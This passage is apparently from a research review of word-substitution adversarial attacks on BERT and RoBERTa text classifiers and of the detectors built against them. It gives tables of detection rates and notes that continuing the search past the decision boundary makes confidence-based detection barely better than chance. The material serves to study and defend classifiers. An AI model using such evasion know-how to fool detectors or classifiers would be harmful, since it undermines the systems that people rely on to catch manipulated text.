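| SST-2 | 42% | 6% | 24% | 3% |
| CoLA | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| RTE | 29% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| MRPC | 38% | 31% | 64% | 0.3% |

Most of the examples stayed below the distance threshold in every case but one. Distance also depends heavily on the victim model. On MRPC, 31% of the examples that fooled BERT crossed the threshold, compared with almost none of those that fooled RoBERTa. Few examples crossed it on SST-2, even though the plots show a clear difference in distance. A strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution, so the average distance can shift considerably without many examples reaching the threshold.

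Examples optimised to lie closer to the training data could still succeed, which counts against a simple rule that closeness defeats an attack.

### Why a successful example looks unusual

Low confidence is expected because these attacks normally stop searching as soon as the label changes. This leaves the text just past the decision boundary, where the victim classifier assigns almost equal probability to two labels.

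Suppose a classifier reduces each review to a single number. Positive reviews centre on +2 and negative ones on −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The boundary between the two labels is at 0, and the classifier labels a review at −2 negative with a confidence above 0.999. If an attack pushes a positive review to −0.1 and stops, the classifier labels it negative with a confidence of only 0.60, and the review lies 1.9 standard deviations from the centre of the negative reviews. Both figures would be the same whether the attack reached −0.1 with "finances", a good film-review synonym or a spelling mistake.

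This also affects detectors that measure distance separately for each label. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the training vectors of each label k:

ln p(z | k) = −½ × MD_k(z)² + constant

A low density means a large Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the label. The method first reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions and discarded outliers, which made the estimates more stable. With a threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered texts, it caught 93.8% of BAE's successful examples on IMDB and 96.6% on AG News, a collection of news items, but only 48.0% on the short sentences of SST-2.

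In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much such detectors rely on the decision boundary by letting attacks continue until the victim was confident in the wrong label. They allowed each detector to flag 10% of unaltered texts. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples each detector caught on SST-2 with a BERT victim. The perplexity detector uses GPT-2 and does not use the victim.

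| Detector | TextFooler, usual stop | TextFooler, continued | BAE, usual stop | BAE, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Low density (Yoo and colleagues) | 62.9% | 31.9% | 44.2% | 19.5% |
| High perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 19.7% | 26.0% |

Against the continued version of BAE, flagging texts by confidence worked hardly better than flagging them at random. People gave the continued and usual examples similar ratings for preserving meaning (3.90 and 3.96 out of 5, averaged over three attacks), so the texts had not noticeably improved. The two detectors had mostly been finding texts near the decision boundary.

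Stopping near the decision boundary only partly explains why these examples can be detected. When BAE's search continued further, confidence still caught 79.2% of its examples on AG News, down from 96.0%, and the figure on Yelp hardly changed. Perplexity detection improved on SST-2, perhaps because the longer search changed more words. Many altered texts are therefore unusual for reasons unrelated to where the search stopped, but these measures cannot show whether the cause is domain mismatch, bad grammar or a poor synonym.

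A text can also look normal because the attack has changed its meaning. Yin and colleagues built a detector that hides random words and switches off random parts of the network to see how much the victim's predictions vary. They then had people relabel BAE's examples on SST-2, and these people reversed the original label for 59.7% of the examples the detector had missed, compared with 13.6% of those it had caught. In one missed example, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". A positive review that has become negative probably resembles the negative reviews in the training data, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. If researchers count such texts as successes, they will underestimate how far genuine adversarial examples lie from the training data.

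### Rare words

Word frequency measures unfamiliarity without relying on the victim's confidence. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the victim's training data. PWWS's substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer than the originals on IMDB and 7 times rarer on SST-2. In one review, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" became "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and a RoBERTa victim went from 99.9% confident that the review was positive to 56.3% confident that it was negative.

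The detector FGWS replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning and flags the text if the target classifier's confidence falls sharply. In one review, it restored the words "smart" and "sweet", which an attack had replaced. On IMDB, FGWS caught 76.4% of the PWWS attack's successful examples and also flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews.

The rarity of the substitutes does not show that rare words are especially good at fooling a classifier. Mozes and colleagues tried replacing random words with random synonyms from WordNet. On IMDB these substitutes were about 67 times rarer than the originals, a much larger gap than PWWS produced, yet the classifier's accuracy fell only from about 93% to 87.3%. When they instead chose the most damaging synonym for each word, accuracy fell to 41.5%, but the substitutes were no rarer than the random ones.

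This result is some evidence against the selection argument, but rarity is only a rough stand-in for domain. IMDB's training reviews probably include "finances" many times. "Helmed" may be rare even in film reviews, but it suits the domain. The synonyms also came from WordNet, not a language model.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compared several attacks with the attempts of 43 people to fool a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews by hand. BAE's substitutes were typically about 7 times rarer than the words they replaced, compared with 12 times for TextFooler and less than twice for the people. So people could sometimes fool the classifier with fairly ordinary words.

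For every attack with both successes and failures, the rarity gap was about the same in successful and failed attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because failed attempts also use the most damaging words the attack can find. A fairer test would compare the words an attack chose with the candidates it rejected.

BAE may also work in many cases by removing evidence of the reviewer's opinion. In its successful attacks in the same study, 19.3% of the words it removed expressed an opinion, according to a standard word list, but only 5.3% of the words it inserted did. If BAE works this way, a neutral word from film writing might do as well as one from accounting.

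Rare-word detection is weaker against BAE than against TextFooler. In tests on IMDB by Yoo and colleagues, the rare-word detector FGWS caught 84.6% of TextFooler's examples but 62.1% of BAE's. BAE gets its replacements from a masked language model, which proposes probable words, and these tend to be common.

### Preparing the victim with text from its own domain

Another way to test whether familiarity matters is to change the victim's training data. Meng and colleagues gave BERT extra contrastive training before it learned the classification task, pairing each text with a version altered by their own attack. This step needs no labels, so the text can come from any source. They used either the task's own dataset or DBpedia, a collection of texts from Wikipedia.

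The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on the finished classifiers.

| Dataset and attack | No extra training | Extra training on own dataset | Extra training on DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.0% | 87.8% | 95.7% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 99.2% | 87.8% | 94.5% |
| IMDB, BAE | 54.0% | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 87.6% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| AG News, PWWS | 63.6% | 55.9% | 60.4% |
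| AG News, BAE | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.3% |

Both kinds of text helped, but the task's own dataset always helped more. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts and IMDB has 25,000, so a shortage of text does not explain why DBpedia helped less. But the classifier later learned from the same texts used for the in-domain training, so the advantage may come from seeing those texts twice rather than from their domain. A third version, trained on film reviews from another source, would have distinguished between these explanations.

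If BAE succeeded mainly by inserting general vocabulary into film reviews, training on DBpedia's Wikipedia text might be especially useful against it. On IMDB, training on DBpedia gave about two thirds of the benefit of in-domain training against BAE, but less than a third against TextFooler. On AG News, however, its share of the benefit was slightly smaller against BAE than against TextFooler. The IMDB tests used 1,000 reviews, so the 2.1-point gap between DBpedia and in-domain training against BAE could easily be chance.

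### A detector adapted to the domain

A masked language model can serve the defender as well as the attacker. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, describe a detector called MLMD. It hides each word of a text in turn, has RoBERTa suggest three replacements, and queries the victim about every resulting version. The score is the share of versions that keep the victim's label:

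S = (number of versions with the same label) / (3 × number of words)

A low score suggests an adversarial example. In tests where TextFooler had altered half the texts to attack a BERT classifier, MLMD correctly labeled 98.3% of texts as altered or unaltered on AG News, 94.6% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2.

MLMD is based on the idea that adversarial examples lie away from normal language and that RoBERTa's suggestions bring them back. But a text just past the classifier's decision boundary would also change label easily, and the MLMD paper gives this as the reason TextFooler's examples are easy to catch. When the researchers left the gaps empty instead of filling them with RoBERTa's suggestions, detection accuracy on TextFooler's AG News examples fell only from 98.3% to 96.1%. Most of the signal therefore came from disturbing the text rather than from the language model's knowledge of normal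 wording.

They also tested a detector adapted to the domain by training RoBERTa further on AG News and IMDB. They report an average gain of less than 1%, but their published accuracies show an average gain of 1.2 percentage points. The gain was about 0.9 points for the two attacks that substitute words and 1.5 points for the two that mainly alter spelling. If the adapted model were mainly catching words from other subjects, one would expect a larger gain for the attacks that substitute words. However, none of the four attacks takes its words from a language model, so the experiment did not include the kind of substitution that domain mismatch should produce.

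Researchers have recently worked mostly on detectors that need less computation and can be used more widely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the computation MLMD needs by skipping unimportant words. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) measures how far a text's vector moves when important words are hidden.

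RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, looks for the substituted words. It uses a model trained to spot words that a small masked language model has inserted into ordinary text, a task close to spotting BAE's changes. The detector masks the most suspicious words and measures how much the victim's confidence changes, which takes only two queries. Zhu and colleagues deliberately use the model without further training. A version further trained on film reviews might detect "finances" more reliably, and one trained on clinical notes might raise fewer false alarms over drug names. No one appears to have tested either version against attacks that use a masked language model.

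A detector aimed specifically at domain could score each word by the gap between a general model and a model of the target domain, the measure suggested earlier:

score(w) = ln p_general(w | c) − ln p_domain(w | c)

With the invented probabilities given earlier for the Roussillon review, "finances" scores ln(0.0009 / 0.0001), or about 2.2, and "performances" scores about −0.1. The score does not use the victim classifier, so the text's distance from the decision boundary would not affect it. It would probably miss changes of meaning, such as replacing "top" with "bottom". Researchers could also score an attack's rejected candidates to see whether the chosen words are further out of domain.

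Even then, a difference would not prove that being out of domain causes the errors. To test that, researchers could run an experiment without a search, replacing the same word in many reviews with either a film word or a word from another subject, chosen at random from pairs matched for frequency, part of speech and sentiment. People would confirm that the review's true label had not changed. The earlier illustration of the selection argument assumed that out-of-domain words flip the victim's label five times as often as others, and this experiment would measure that ratio.
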